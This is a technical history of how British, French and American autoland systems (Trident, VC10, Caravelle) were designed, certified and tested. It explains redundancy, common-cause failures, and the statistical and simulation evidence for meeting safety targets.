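In 1961 the board issued a working document, British Civil Airworthiness Requirements (BCAR) Paper 367, *Airworthiness Requirements for Autoflare and Automatic Landing*. Seven years later the requirements were still in technical notes and drafts, because the board didn't want to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. Automatic landing systems had so many connections and dependencies that conventional requirements seemed too constraining. The authorities therefore specified a level of safety, and the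 designer had to show by analysis and tests that the system achieved it. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes this change as a turning point in certification. It left Smiths and Elliott free to meet the same target with quite different equipment.

To compare an autopilot with the target, engineers needed to know how often it failed and how long the aircraft depended on it:

chance of failure during a landing = failure rate × exposure time

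The period of risk was usually the last 30 seconds before touchdown, or roughly the last 300 feet of descent. If a channel fails on average once in 1,000 hours, its chance of failing in those 30 seconds is about 8 in a million. If every such failure in fog caused a fatal accident, the risk would be about 80 times the target. To meet the target on its own, the channel would have to average about 83,000 hours between failures, more than nine years of continuous flight.

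### Fail-passive and fail-operational

British engineers of the 1960s generally used "fail-soft" for a fail-passive system, which disconnects after a failure without disturbing the flight path, and "failure-survival" for a fail-operational one, which can still finish the landing.

A fail-passive system gives the pilot much more time than an autopilot that fails with a hardover. In the earlier example, a pilot had at most 0.9 seconds to respond to a severe hardover at 50 feet. If the autopilot disconnects passively at that height, the aircraft continues down at 12 feet per second and takes about 4 seconds to reach the ground. A pilot who can see the runway can use that time to land, and one who can't may be able to go around. If nobody does anything, the wheels hit at 12 feet per second, which is faster than the 10 feet per second that airliner landing gear is usually designed to withstand.

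| Conditions | What the pilot can do after a failure | What the system needed |
|---|---|---|
| Category II, with a decision height of at least 100 feet | Land by eye or go around | Fail-passive |
| Autoflare, with the runway in sight | Steer, but perhaps not judge the flare | Fail-operational in pitch, fail-passive in steering |
| Category III, then below 400 metres of runway visual range | Perhaps too little to land safely | Fail-operational |

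The last row follows Brown and Gurney, of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, who wrote that engineers around the world had generally accepted this requirement. But nearly a decade after it was first set, experience with fog and better equipment had revived interest in simpler fail-passive autopilots for Category III.

The middle row comes from the BAC One-Eleven, a British short-haul jet whose makers planned for automatic landing in stages. Webber and Page (1963), in *The BAC One-Eleven and All Weather Landing*, describe an autoflare system that would keep working after a failure in pitch but would only fail passively in steering. They thought a pilot could safely take over the steering at a low height if the autopilot still controlled pitch and the automatic throttle still controlled speed. They hoped this would allow landings with a cloud base of 100 feet and visibility of about 400 yards.

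Full redundancy was expensive, which made the half measure attractive. The equipment might cost 3 or 4 per cent of the price of a large long-range jet, but 9 or 10 per cent for a short-haul one. BAC's cheaper options started with a single autopilot and a limit on the effect of a hardover in pitch. But that limit did not protect against faults that moved the controls slowly, which were also missing from the American hardover tests. A fully fail-passive system therefore had to monitor both pitch and roll for slow and sudden faults.

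### Three channels on the Trident

Smiths used three channels in parallel for both pitch and roll, an arrangement known as triplex. Each channel had its own power supply and servo motor, and all three motors drove the same control. If one channel developed a hardover, the other two motors held its motor back. Once the torque reached a set value, a switch disengaged that motor.

Motors and switches carried out this vote. The two remaining channels could finish the landing. If another fault then made them disagree, there was no majority to show which was right, so the pair could only fail passively.

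Using the failure rate above, the chance that two of the three channels fail independently in the last 30 seconds is

3 × (8.3 in a million)² ≈ 2 in ten billion

The 3 is there because three different pairs can fail. The result is about 500 times better than the target.

The arrangement also reversed the old preference for a weak servo. Each motor had to be able to fly the aircraft alone, so together they could produce three times the torque needed. Smiths added a device to keep the motors from overstressing the controls. On the test aircraft, a pilot couldn't always overpower the autopilot, so sensors near the control column disconnected it when he pushed with more than about 40 pounds of force. The disconnect button was stiff while the autopilot was engaged and loose afterwards, so the pilot could feel whether it had disconnected.

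Smiths triplicated only part of the system. McKinlay's rudder system had two channels, because a passive failure was unlikely to endanger the aircraft. The automatic throttle wasn't designed to keep working after a failure, since the crew could move the throttles by hand. But it compared signals from two airspeed systems, and the positions of the throttles, so that a fault wouldn't cause a large change of speed near the ground.

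A triplex system could still go wrong in several ways. Three sets of 1960s electronics never agreed exactly, so Smiths linked the channels to keep them in step, but a fault could spread through a badly designed link. The torque switches were a compromise. Tripping too late could let a faulty motor strain the controls for longer, but tripping too easily disconnected healthy channels, and these nuisance disconnects later troubled the Trident in service. If two channels shared the same error, they would outvote the one that was working.

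### Two monitored channels on the VC10

Elliott used two autopilots and gave each a monitor, an arrangement called duplicate-monitored. Only one autopilot controlled the landing at a time. If its output differed from its monitor's by more than a set amount, it disconnected and the other took over. One monitored autopilot was therefore fail-passive, and two with an automatic changeover were fail-operational.

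*The Practical Design and Testing of the Automatic Monitoring System in the VC 10* (Howard, 1963) describes a second computer that calculated the same commands as the autopilot and a comparator that measured the difference between them. Elliott used simpler checks where it could. For example, a working servo never lags far behind its command for long, so a persistent gap meant the servo had failed.

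The comparator also had to fail safely. While the two signals agreed, it produced an alternating current that kept an amplifier oscillating, and the oscillation held two relays closed. A disagreement, a broken wire or a fault inside the comparator stopped the oscillation, which opened the relays and disconnected the autopilot.

Comparing a computer's output with a monitor's saved engineers an enormous amount of analysis. Howard considered it impossible to trace every way every component might fail. With a monitor, engineers usually didn't need to know what had gone wrong inside a computer, because a significant error would make the two outputs disagree. They had to study in detail only the places where a single fault could affect both the computer and the monitor.

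The pilot's pitch control was one of these places. Turning a wheel moved two matched electrical controls, one for the autopilot and one for the monitor. During the flare, a brake held both in position. But if a solenoid lost power, a spring-loaded cam would snap both to the centre. The autopilot would suddenly change the aircraft's pitch, and the monitor might not detect the fault because it had the same wrong input.

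Elliott responded by adding a small switch that disconnected the autopilot as soon as the cam moved. The designers arranged the circuit so that if the switch stuck, the pitch wheel would have no effect the next time a pilot engaged the autopilot. The pilot would notice and report this, so mechanics could find the fault before the switch was needed.

Elliott sometimes made the monitor less independent of the autopilot on purpose. Small differences in how the two handled rate-gyroscope signals could cause a false alarm, so the engineers sent the same signal to both. This meant the monitor could no longer detect a faulty gyroscope. The engineers accepted this after testing every kind of gyroscope failure they could think of and finding the effects tolerable.

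The changeover was a weak point. The standby autopilot followed the active one to be ready to take over, but Lumsden writes that the two were often slightly out of sync. When they were, the aircraft lurched at the changeover and the second autopilot disconnected as well.

Howard thought that a false disconnection every 50 hours would be safe enough with two autopilots, though too frequent for serviceability or the crew's confidence. If the autopilots disconnect independently, both do so in the last 30 seconds of about 3 landings in 100 million, which meets the target. But if one changeover in ten also disconnects the second autopilot, the rate rises to about 17 in a million, or 170 times the target if every such landing ends in a fatal accident. On that same assumption, even one disconnection in 1,000 hours, the limit Elliott set for each monitored section, would give a rate 8 times the target.

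Elliott had expected two monitored autopilots to be lighter and cheaper than three channels, but Lumsden found little difference in the end. By 1980, most high-authority flight control systems could survive at least one failure. In *Progress in the use of automatic flight controls in safety critical applications*, Howard expected later systems to survive at least two.

### Failures that reach every channel

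The calculation for three channels gave a tiny risk because it assumed that they fail independently. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of failures disable all of them at once:

1% × 8.3 in a million ≈ 8 in 100 million

Engineers call these common-cause failures. In this example they are about 400 times as likely as two independent failures, and they alone use up most of the target. A fourth channel wouldn't help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. The designer has to find and remove the shared causes.

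The Boeing 707 had four independent electrical generating systems, and the calculated chance of losing all of them was minute. Yet a single event had cut all electrical power to a 707 on a passenger flight. In *A Review of the Boeing Lower Weather Minimums Program*, Utterstrom and Gannett (1963) wrote that one mechanic or a thimbleful of aluminium chips could cause such an event, and that Boeing was becoming "increasingly aware of the frequent occurrence of highly improbable events".

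British engineers also worried about this and put much of their work into keeping the channels separate. Smiths had its Comet test aircraft rewired with three separate electrical systems during a year-long conversion. A fault analysis team looked for short circuits and broken connections that could carry a failure from one channel to another, and its findings changed the design, the tests and the overhaul instructions. On the VC10, the autopilot and its monitor had separate connectors, power supplies and airspeed probes, so that ice or an insect in one probe wouldn't affect both.

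But every channel still followed the same ILS beams. If a transmitter sent a wrong signal, the channels could all agree and still steer the aircraft to the wrong place. Utterstrom and Gannett pointed out that the aircraft's designer had no direct control over equipment on the ground.

Redundancy can also disappear without anyone noticing. Howard called a failure dormant if it removes a protection but has no immediate effect on the aircraft. Suppose a standby channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and mechanics check it only every 100 hours. On average, there is a 5 per cent chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it. The chance of losing the active channel in the last 30 seconds with no working standby is then

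5% × 8.3 in a million ≈ 4 in ten million

That is four times the target. Checking every 10 hours would reduce the risk to about 4 in 100 million, so the landing's safety depends on the maintenance schedule as well as the design. Automatic checks in flight can shorten the interval further.

Howard thought no realistic amount of service experience could prove the system met the target. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each making 2,000 landings a year, would need 300 years.

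McKinlay's more modest plan was for a fleet of 25 to 50 aircraft to use the system first in fair weather. About two years of flying would give enough data to check the assumed failure rate. With 50 aircraft each flying 2,000 hours a year, a channel that fails once in 1,000 hours would fail about 200 times in two years, which is enough to measure its failure rate. But if 1 per cent of those failures were common to all channels, the airline would expect to see only two of them. That is far too few to measure how often all the channels fail together, which is the most important number in the calculation.

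The safety case therefore combined measured failure rates with an engineering judgement that the channels were independent enough, which remained difficult to make. The abstract of *Planning for super safety* (2000) attributes all modern air transport accidents either to fail-safe protection that was missing or broke down, or to extremely remote combinations of failures.

### Too ambitious or too cautious

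Boeing's engineers supported greater reliability but doubted that anyone knew how to limit failures to one in ten million. They asked how much an airline should pay to improve on one in a million. They preferred to start with conditions where the pilot could still monitor the landing and take over, and estimated the practical limit at about 250 yards of visibility from a height of 70 feet. For the new 727, Boeing planned two pitch channels so that the autopilot would fail passively.

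Douglas, another American manufacturer, counted the crew as part of the redundancy. Saul and Wilson (1963), in *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft*, described the pilot, the copilot and the autopilot as three ways of controlling the DC-9. They acknowledged that this worked only if someone recognised a failure promptly and the parts shared by all three were reliable. The design was sensible and much cheaper for an approach to 100 feet, but the two pilots might not have time to act in the last few seconds of a landing in fog.

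Others thought Britain was being too careful. In March 1963 Stewart argued that radio beams and autopilots had reduced the risk so far that airlines should "steel themselves" to accept the remaining risk. The military had already accepted it. In Hansard (1964), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister confirmed that some RAF bombers and Argosy transports had fully automatic landing systems, while the Trident and VC10 airliners had to meet "exacting safety standards" and were not expected to operate in poor visibility until 1969.

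Stewart's argument is stronger than it may look. If 1 landing in 100 is in thick fog, a single channel that fails in 8 of every million such landings adds about 8 fatal accidents per 100 million landings overall, even if every failure is fatal. That is less than a tenth of the existing landing risk. But for passengers on the foggy flight, the added risk would be about eight times the ordinary risk of landing, and they could avoid it by diverting to another airport. One early crash might also have set automatic landing back for years. Webber and Page expected it would be hard to win the confidence of passengers, pilots and regulators.

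### The American rule of November 1965

In the United States, the obstacle was a minimum height for using the autopilot, which was never less than 50 feet in cloud. On 22 November 1965, the Federal Aviation Agency issued an amendment that allowed individual airlines to use an approved system to touchdown on two conditions. The flight manual could not list any altitude loss for a malfunction of the autopilot and its coupler, and the agency's Administrator had to find that using the system to touchdown would not otherwise affect safety.

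Two industry associations objected to the zero, saying it would exclude systems that allowed small, easily controlled departures from the intended path. The agency thought they probably meant the slight change in height that can occur when a pilot takes over from the autopilot. It replied that this didn't count, because the figure in the flight manual covered only malfunctions. But it opposed approving any system that could make an unintended movement, "however small", saying that such a system lacked the necessary safeguards.

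This was strict, but a small loss of height can be serious in the flare. Suppose a fault reduces the load on the aircraft to 0.5 *g* for half a second just before touchdown. The aircraft loses only 2 feet, but its rate of descent increases by 8 feet per second, so a gentle touchdown at 2 feet per second becomes one at 10.

However, an autopilot could have an altitude loss of zero without finishing the landing, for example if it disconnected at 20 feet without moving the controls. Under the second condition, the Administrator decided whether that was safe enough. The British target covered both dangers, since a fatal accident counted whether the autopilot had moved the controls wrongly or had stopped working when the crew needed it.

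Eighteen days before the American amendment, Roy Jenkins, Britain's Minister of Aviation, told Parliament that a completely automatic landing system still needed more research and development before it could be certificated for civil use (Hansard, 1965). Some of BEA's Tridents already carried equipment that he believed would go a long way towards that goal, but for now the airline used it only within certain visibility limits.

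## 1964 to 1980: Automatic landing enters airline service one step at a time

The Tridents that Jenkins described were already making part of the landing automatically on some passenger flights. *Automatic Landing* (1964), an article on the Trident's flight control system, says that the aircraft's designers had always intended it to land fully automatically one day. BEA began with autoflare, in which the autopilot controlled only the flare, because this part of the landing depended least on the airport. An automatic flare needs a radio altimeter, which the aircraft carries, while automatic steering needs a localizer beam accurate enough to follow onto the runway, which few airports had.

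For an autoflare landing, the crew approached on autopilot until they could see the runway. They then switched off the autopilot's roll control and left its pitch control on. A pilot steered by hand while the autopilot raised the nose, and could disconnect the autopilot if the flare looked wrong.

On 10 June 1965, a Trident carried 80 passengers from Paris to Heathrow and landed using Autoflare, so a pilot must have been steering. *Ear‐to‐ground*, published the following month, called it an Autoflare landing, and the Air Registration Board had approved the system only for Autoflare a week before the flight. Popular accounts often exaggerate how much was automatic. London Air Travel's *BA100* (2019) calls it the first fully automatic landing of a commercial passenger aircraft, and MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* (2026) says that neither pilot touched the controls.

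Next, the automatic throttle closed the throttles during the flare, on a signal from the radio altimeter. As localizers improved, crews could leave the autopilot's roll control engaged for longer, and eventually until touchdown. According to a contributor to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, an online discussion among aviation professionals, a BEA Trident first did this with passengers on 16 May 1967, on a flight from Nice to Heathrow. A Pan American Boeing 727 had done so 11 weeks earlier, on a flight from Montego Bay to New York.

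### The first landings in fog

The Trident first landed automatically in dense fog at Heathrow on 4 November 1966, according to *Trident Autoland*, another online discussion. The aircraft had made about 1,500 autoflare landings by then. Some accounts date the fog landing to 4 November 1964 and describe a commercial flight, which is very unlikely because the Air Registration Board didn't approve even autoflare until June 1965. The matching day and month suggest that someone copied the year wrongly. The 1966 landing was probably a test, since it came six months before the Trident's first automatic touchdown with passengers.

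The French had landed an airliner blind before that, in trials of the Caravelle. Airbus' *Getting to Grips with Category II and III Operations* (2001) dates the first automatic landing without visibility in those trials to 5 March 1963, at Toulouse. In September 1964 the French authorities approved the Caravelle for Category II, but they allowed automatic flares only on training flights. With passengers aboard, the pilot had to take over at 50 feet and flare by hand. By early 1967, Caravelles had made 10,000 automatic approaches, 3,500 of which ended in an automatic touchdown.

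Sources disagree about when the Caravelle gained Category III approval. *The first autoland in commercial service?* gives March 1967, Airbus gives November 1968, and Thomas gives 28 December 1968, the date used in the first section. The dates may differ partly because regulators approve an aircraft's equipment separately from an airline's use of it. The sources agree that Air Inter made the first commercial landing in Category IIIa conditions, at Paris on 9 January 1969. The runway visual range was 200 metres and the cloud base was 20 metres. Air Inter made seven more landings in such conditions that day.

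The Caravelle did this with a single-channel autopilot and the pilot as the backup. An aircraft that leaves the cloud at 20 metres is about 5 seconds from the runway, so the pilot saw the lights briefly before touchdown. It also helped that the Caravelle was easy to flare and that its low wing loading allowed a slower landing. One contributor to *Trident Autoland* says the pilot flared by hand below 50 feet even in Category IIIa, but most accounts describe an automatic touchdown. The contributor may have been thinking of the 1964 approval.

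The Trident took longer to reach Category III but went further. It gained Category II approval with two channels in February 1968 and with all three in September, but BEA began full Category II operation only in the winter of 1970–71. In 1972 the Trident was approved for Category IIIa landings with a runway visual range of 200 metres and a decision height of 12 feet. At that height the aircraft is well into the flare. Under BLEU's flare law, it is descending at less than 5 feet per second and is nearly 4 seconds from touchdown.

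Category IIIb followed in 1975. If visibility is 75 metres, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second covers the visible distance in just over a second, so the crew also need help after touchdown. The Trident had automatic rudder control for steering along the runway, and a display to guide the pilot if that failed.

### What slowed the airlines down

The Trident's torque switches caused nuisance disconnects in service. If the normal disagreement between channels followed a bell curve and took a new value every second, a switch that tripped at three standard deviations would disconnect a healthy channel in the last 30 seconds of about 8 per cent of landings. A switch set to five standard deviations would do so in about 1 landing in 60,000, but a faulty motor could push harder before the switch tripped. According to Easson's *The development of Automatic Landing*, engineers eventually solved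 the problem with switches that had a controlled amount of slack. Presumably the slack let the channels differ slightly without pushing against one another.

A nuisance disconnect does little harm on a clear day, but in bad weather it can prevent a crew from landing. *The development of Automatic Landing* includes another contributor's recollection, written some 40 years later, of a BOAC VC10 that diverted to Boston in about 1970 because of bad weather and long delays at New York. The crew abandoned their first approach, and the automatic system failed on the second. They flew the third by hand but saw nothing at the end of it. They then landed at a nearby military airfield with about 15 minutes' fuel left.

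Airports often lagged behind the aircraft. When Pan American made its automatic landing in February 1967, Chicago O'Hare was the only American airport with a Category II ILS, so the 727 used a Category I beam. Britain had no Category III ILS until 1968. According to Lumsden, BOAC expected the shortage of suitable ILS equipment to delay Category IIIa more than its aircraft or crews would.

Crews also needed training, and the Trident carried three pilots. BOAC aimed to have all its VC10 co-pilots but only half its captains trained for Category II by January 1970. Its long-haul pilots made few landings and preferred to use them to practise flying by hand. Many also distrusted the automatic system because it was unreliable.

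The equipment was expensive to buy and maintain. A BEA fitter recalls in *The development of Automatic Landing* that each of the Trident's gyros cost £3,000, then enough to buy a small house, and that the aircraft carried three of almost everything. Once the system became reliable, it prevented many diversions, so BEA had to send engineers to retrieve aircraft from other airports less often. Passengers who landed at Heathrow in fog sometimes had trouble getting home because the fog had also stopped the traffic.

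### How the VC10 lost its autoland

The VC10 made its first automatic landing on a scheduled flight in 1967. During flight tests, the third aircraft floated too far along the runway before touching down. Elliott and the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), the VC10's maker, had to reprogram the flare computer to allow for differences between individual aircraft. In late 1969, 6 of the 17 Super VC10s had full clearance for automatic landings, and only in Category I conditions or better.

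According to Lumsden, the VC10 was only inches from the correct path at 150 feet, and its automatic landing system landed successfully in headwinds of 30 knots and crosswinds of 28 knots. But the system never stopped disconnecting unnecessarily. Although the VC10 was certificated for Category II in 1969, disconnects were always too frequent for Category III.

Chris Mitchell, who worked on the VC10's radios, calculated how often the aircraft could be ready for Category III. After a defect, an aircraft needed about four weeks with everything working before it could regain its Category III status. If defects occur at random,

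share of time ready = e^(−28 ÷ average days between defects)

In a recollection reproduced in *The development of Automatic Landing*, Mitchell says he calculated that at best one aircraft in the fleet would be ready half the time. With 17 aircraft, that means each would have a defect about every 8 days. BAC's specialists checked his work and found only that he had left out the wiring. Including it made the result slightly worse.

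Redundancy was part of the problem. The VC10 had two autopilots, each with a monitor, so it carried four copies of the equipment for each job, and all four had to work. If each copy had a defect every 32 days and an aircraft needed only one copy, about 7 of the 17 aircraft would be ready at any time. With four copies, an aircraft would have a defect every 8 days, and the average number ready would fall to 0.5. The extra equipment made a landing safer once it had begun, but reduced the chance that the aircraft could attempt one.

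BOAC also used the system too little to find out quickly whether a repair had worked. The VC10s made about 3,500 automatic landings, fewer than three a month for each aircraft, before BOAC's successor, British Airways, gave up the system. If a fault disconnects the autopilot on 1 landing in 20, an aircraft needs about 60 automatic landings in a row without a disconnection before engineers can be 95 per cent confident that a repair has made the fault less frequent. At fewer than three landings a month, that takes about two years.

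British Airways decided in 1973 to remove the system and return to Category I limits. Lumsden thinks low use on BOAC's routes was almost certainly one of the main reasons, since many of its destinations in Africa and Asia seldom had fog. BEA's Tridents flew among foggy European cities and often returned to Heathrow, so BEA had more reason to pay for improvements and more landings to test them on.

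### What good-weather landings could prove

BOAC had planned to submit its good-weather automatic landings to the Board of Trade as evidence for approval to use Category II limits. This was reasonable because, as in BLEU's trials, the autopilot followed the same radio signals with or without fog. If it disconnects at 50 feet on a clear day, the pilot lands by hand and the engineers can study the failure. Including good-weather landings also produces evidence much faster. If 1 landing in 100 is in thick fog, an airline that counts only foggy landings needs 100 times as long to collect the same number.

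The signals aren't always the same, however. Airbus warns that even in good visibility, automatic landings require the ILS to perform well enough and the airport to protect its beams from interference. *The development of Automatic Landing* includes an account of a demonstration of Lockheed's TriStar airliner at Doha, where a new hangar had bent the localizer beam. The pilots had their hands on top of the instrument panel, and passengers could watch on the cabin screens. At the bend, the aircraft began to yaw and roll, and the swings grew quickly. The pilots grabbed the controls and landed safely, but only because they could see well enough to take over.

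Good-weather landings are also poor evidence about very rare failures. If the true accident rate is *p*, the chance of no accident in *n* independent landings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* landings without an accident, therefore,

95 per cent upper limit on the accident rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table applies this rule to the airliners' records, assuming that the automatic system caused no accidents. The British target was one fatal accident in ten million landings.

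| Automatic landings | Upper limit on the accident rate | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 autoflare landings by one Trident, to November 1966 | 1 in 500 | 20,000 times |
| 3,500 by the Caravelle to early 1967, or by the VC10 to its cancellation | About 1 in 1,200 | About 8,600 times |
| 50,000 by the Trident in service, to 1980 | 6 in 100,000 | 600 times |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | Equal |

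So 15 years of Trident service could show, at best, that the risk was no more than 600 times the target. Even this overstates the evidence, because in most of those landings the pilot could probably have seen the runway and corrected a mistake. If 1,000 of the 50,000 landings were in thick fog, the upper limit on the risk of landing in fog, based on those landings alone, would be 3 in 1,000.

Service experience was much better for measuring common problems. A problem that occurs in 1 landing in 1,000 would happen about 50 times in 50,000, enough to estimate its rate to within about 30 per cent. Engineers could therefore measure nuisance disconnects, see whether a change to the torque switches had reduced them and, as McKinlay had planned, check the failure rates they had assumed for individual channels. Airlines also learned whether mechanics could keep the equipment working and whether crews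 would use it.

The landings could also expose a very large error in the safety analysis. If the true accident rate had been 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 times the target, engineers would have expected about five accidents in 50,000 landings, and the chance of having none would have been less than 1 per cent. But at 1 in a million, still ten times the target, the chance of having none would have been 95 per cent. To rule out a risk of that size, engineers had to rely on designs that could survive failures and on what Howard called "techniques in safety assessment".

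## 1968 to 2000: What a certificate for automatic landing rests on

An automatic landing can go wrong even when all the equipment is working. A gust can push the aircraft sideways just before touchdown, or a bend in the radio beam can lead it away from the centreline. Extra channels don't help, because they all respond the same way. A manufacturer therefore also had to show that a working system would almost never land the aircraft in the wrong place. No test programme could include enough landings to show this directly, so regulators accepted calculations and simulated landings, backed by a small number of real ones.

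### Touchdown limits

The FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems* (1968) set a standard for ordinary accuracy. In about 95 per cent of landings, the aircraft's centreline had to be within 27 feet of the runway's, and the touchdown points had to fall within a 1,500-foot stretch. If the sideways errors follow a bell curve, 27 feet corresponds to a standard deviation of 13.5 feet. The standard deviation in BLEU's 100 approaches at Woodbridge was about 71 feet, so the FAA wanted more than five times that accuracy.

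The FAA asked for a computer analysis of landings in the most adverse practical combination of conditions, in which the outer wheels still had to stay at least 5 feet from the edge of a 150-foot runway. But engineers can disagree about which combinations are practical. The FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems (ALS)* (1971) replaced this test with a probabilistic one, under which landing outside the permitted area had to be "improbable".

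The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (AC 120-28D, 1999) gives specific numbers. It replaced the 1971 circular, and the FAA cancelled it on 20 May 2026. Its probabilities carry over into the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*, which is now in force alongside the FAA's 2018 criteria for airlines. Aircraft approved under older circulars keep their approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own text for aircraft, *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022). The accuracy limits in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) are almost the same as the FAA's, but EASA adds a second set for when one condition is at its worst.

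| Event | Highest acceptable probability | EASA's figure with one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 feet past the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown more than 2,700 feet past it (3,000 feet in the last column) | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown that loads the structure to its design limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
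| Wing or engine touches the ground | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

The last column matters because an average can hide a bad case. Suppose 1 landing in 100 has the centre of gravity at its forward limit, and 5 in 100,000 of those landings are short. These short landings add only 5 in 10 million to the average, but the system fails EASA's second test.

The sideways limit is stricter than the old 27-foot standard. If the outer wheels are 15 feet from the aircraft's centreline, the aircraft can land up to 55 feet from the runway's centreline. With a standard deviation of 13.5 feet, it would land farther out than that in about 5 landings in 100,000, nearly 50 times the permitted rate. To meet the limit, the standard deviation has to be no more than about 11 feet.

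Manufacturers couldn't lower these probabilities by averaging in the landings that pilots make by hand. AC 120-28D required an automatic landing to be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing by eye, so manufacturers couldn't justify a less reliable system by arguing that fog is rare enough for it to add little risk overall.

### Stability margins

The analysis starts with the control law, which engineers know exactly because they wrote it. Under BLEU's flare law, an aircraft that is 5 feet too high at the start of an 8.5-second flare is about 0.8 feet too high at the end. If it starts 10 feet too high, it ends about 1.5 feet too high. Doubling the starting error doubles the final error, so engineers who have tested both cases can predict the result of a 7-foot error without testing it. Such predictions are harder to make for a system that learned its behaviour from examples.

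The prediction holds only if the aircraft responds promptly, because a long delay makes the swings grow. The gain margin is how many times larger the gain could be before that happened. For a flare in which the aircraft reaches the commanded rate of descent after a fixed delay,

gain margin = 1.57 × *k* ÷ delay

where *k* is the flare's time constant and 1.57 is half of π. With BLEU's 4.5 seconds and a delay of 1.5 seconds, the margin is 4.7. A component that is 10 per cent out of adjustment therefore comes nowhere near making the flare unstable.

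A real autopilot has several loops with different lags, so engineers also measure the margin. They break the feedback loop, feed in a slow oscillation, record how large and how late the response is, and repeat this at higher frequencies. At the frequency where the response is half a cycle late, the feedback reinforces a swing instead of opposing it. If the response there is a quarter the size of the input, the gain margin is 4. EASA tells manufacturers to investigate the gain changes and shifted zero points that normal equipment tolerances allow.

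### Simulated landings

Engineers then combine the control law with equations that model the aircraft's aerodynamics, engines, controls and landing gear. For each simulated landing, the computer picks a wind, turbulence, weight, centre of gravity, approach speed, runway slope and beam error at random, with common values coming up more often than rare ones. It then calculates where and how hard the aircraft touches down. No pilot takes part, so the simulation can run much faster than real time.

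By the rule in the previous section, it takes about 3 million landings with none outside a limit to show that the probability is below 1 in a million. Simulating them at one second each would take five weeks. Engineers can instead simulate a few thousand landings and extrapolate from the spread of the results, but they may miss the effect of rare conditions. Suppose turbulence doubles the sideways errors in 1 landing in 1,000. The overall standard deviation increases by less than 0.2 per cent, which is too small to detect in 10,000 landings. But a system that would otherwise land outside the limit once in a million landings now does so about 15 times in a million.

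The simulated wind therefore has to be realistic. In one of the models that the FAA accepts,

wind at height *z* = wind at 10 metres × (0.57 + 0.43 log₁₀ *z*)

where *z* is in metres. If the headwind is 20 knots at 10 metres, it is about 27 knots at 60 metres and 15 or 16 at 3 metres. An aircraft descending between those heights loses 11 knots of headwind in about 16 seconds, and the autopilot has to make up for the lost lift. The model adds turbulence with a typical strength of 15 per cent of the wind speed, the same figure as in the 1971 circular.

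The wind speeds in this model come from a sample of about 2,000 from British airlines' operations worldwide. That sample is too small to show how strong the wind is in the worst landing in a million. Operating limits help, because the flight manual lists the winds used in the analysis, and these can become limits on landing in low visibility. The usual figures have stayed the same since 1968: a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind.

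### What the flight tests check

EASA notes that manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings to check the simulation. If all 100 go well, this shows only that fewer than about 3 in 100 go badly. A hundred landings also give the standard deviation only to within about 14 per cent. If the true value is 14 per cent higher than the simulated one, a system that seems to just meet the 1-in-a-million limit has an actual rate of about 18 in a million.

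Engineers therefore compare individual landings as well as averages. They record the wind, the control movements and the aircraft's path, then simulate the same landing. If the simulated aircraft follows the real one closely through the approach, flare and touchdown, they have more reason to trust the model in combinations of conditions that nobody has flown in.

Test crews can't choose the wind, so the FAA accepts four landings in at least 80 per cent of the limiting wind if the crews have tried to fly in the full limit. For a 15-knot crosswind limit, that means at least 12 knots. EASA also accepts four landings, but asks for evidence that the autopilot still had control to spare and that the simulation matched the flights.

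Regulators also limit how far a manufacturer can extrapolate to higher airports. In the thinner air at 8,000 feet, an aircraft flies about 13 per cent faster than at sea level, so it descends 13 per cent faster on the same slope. With the help of simulation, test landings at 1,000 feet can support approval up to 6,000 feet, and landings at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000. If the test landings are at 11,000 feet or above, simulation cannot extend the approval any higher.

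### The Super VC10 programme of 1968 and 1969

BAC and Elliott had made more than 150 automatic touchdowns in the first phase of their trials. The work was going well until they tested the third aircraft, which floated too far and touched down very softly.

Under BLEU's flare law, a small difference between aircraft could cause both symptoms, although the VC10's flare computer may have worked differently. The law aims the aircraft at a level 9 feet below the runway. If an aircraft consistently flies a few feet above the intended path, it levels off closer to the runway surface and takes longer to touch down. The table assumes a speed of 70 metres per second.

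| Steady height error | Length of flare | Extra distance before touchdown | Rate of descent at touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 seconds | None | 2.0 feet per second |
| 2 feet high | 9.4 seconds | 220 feet | 1.6 feet per second |
| 5 feet high | 11.7 seconds | 750 feet | 0.9 feet per second |
| 8 feet high | 17.7 seconds | 2,100 feet | 0.2 feet per second |

The effect is predictable but not proportional. Going from 2 feet to 8 multiplies the extra distance by almost ten, and at 9 feet the aircraft never lands.

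The problem appeared just as BOAC needed the aircraft for its summer flights, so flight testing stopped until the following winter. The engineers reprogrammed the flare computer and ran intensive simulations and tests on ground rigs. In a hangar at Wisley, BAC's airfield in southern England, they measured the frequency response of the controls and autopilot on the aircraft itself, with the feedback loop open and with it closed.

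The engineers had to improve their models of turbulence and of noise in the ILS beam before the simulations matched the flight records as closely as possible. According to Lumsden, BAC changed how it managed the work because testing the system took so many runs. Engineers on the ground predicted how the system would perform and used flights to check their predictions, rather than developing the system in flight. This reduced flying time and commercial risk, and the same techniques later helped BAC improve the One-Eleven's automatic landings.

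BAC flight-tested the new flare computer that winter and found it satisfactory. The aircraft was cleared for winds of up to 25 knots, tailwinds of up to 10 knots, and airfields up to 6,000 feet above sea level. The 25-knot limit covered more than 98 per cent of the winds at Heathrow.

The third aircraft is a good argument for real flights. A simulation contains only the variations that engineers have thought to include, and tests on this aircraft revealed one they had underestimated. But three aircraft are a small sample. If 1 aircraft in 10 had the problem, tests on three would miss it about 73 per cent of the time.

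### Uneven ground and bent beams

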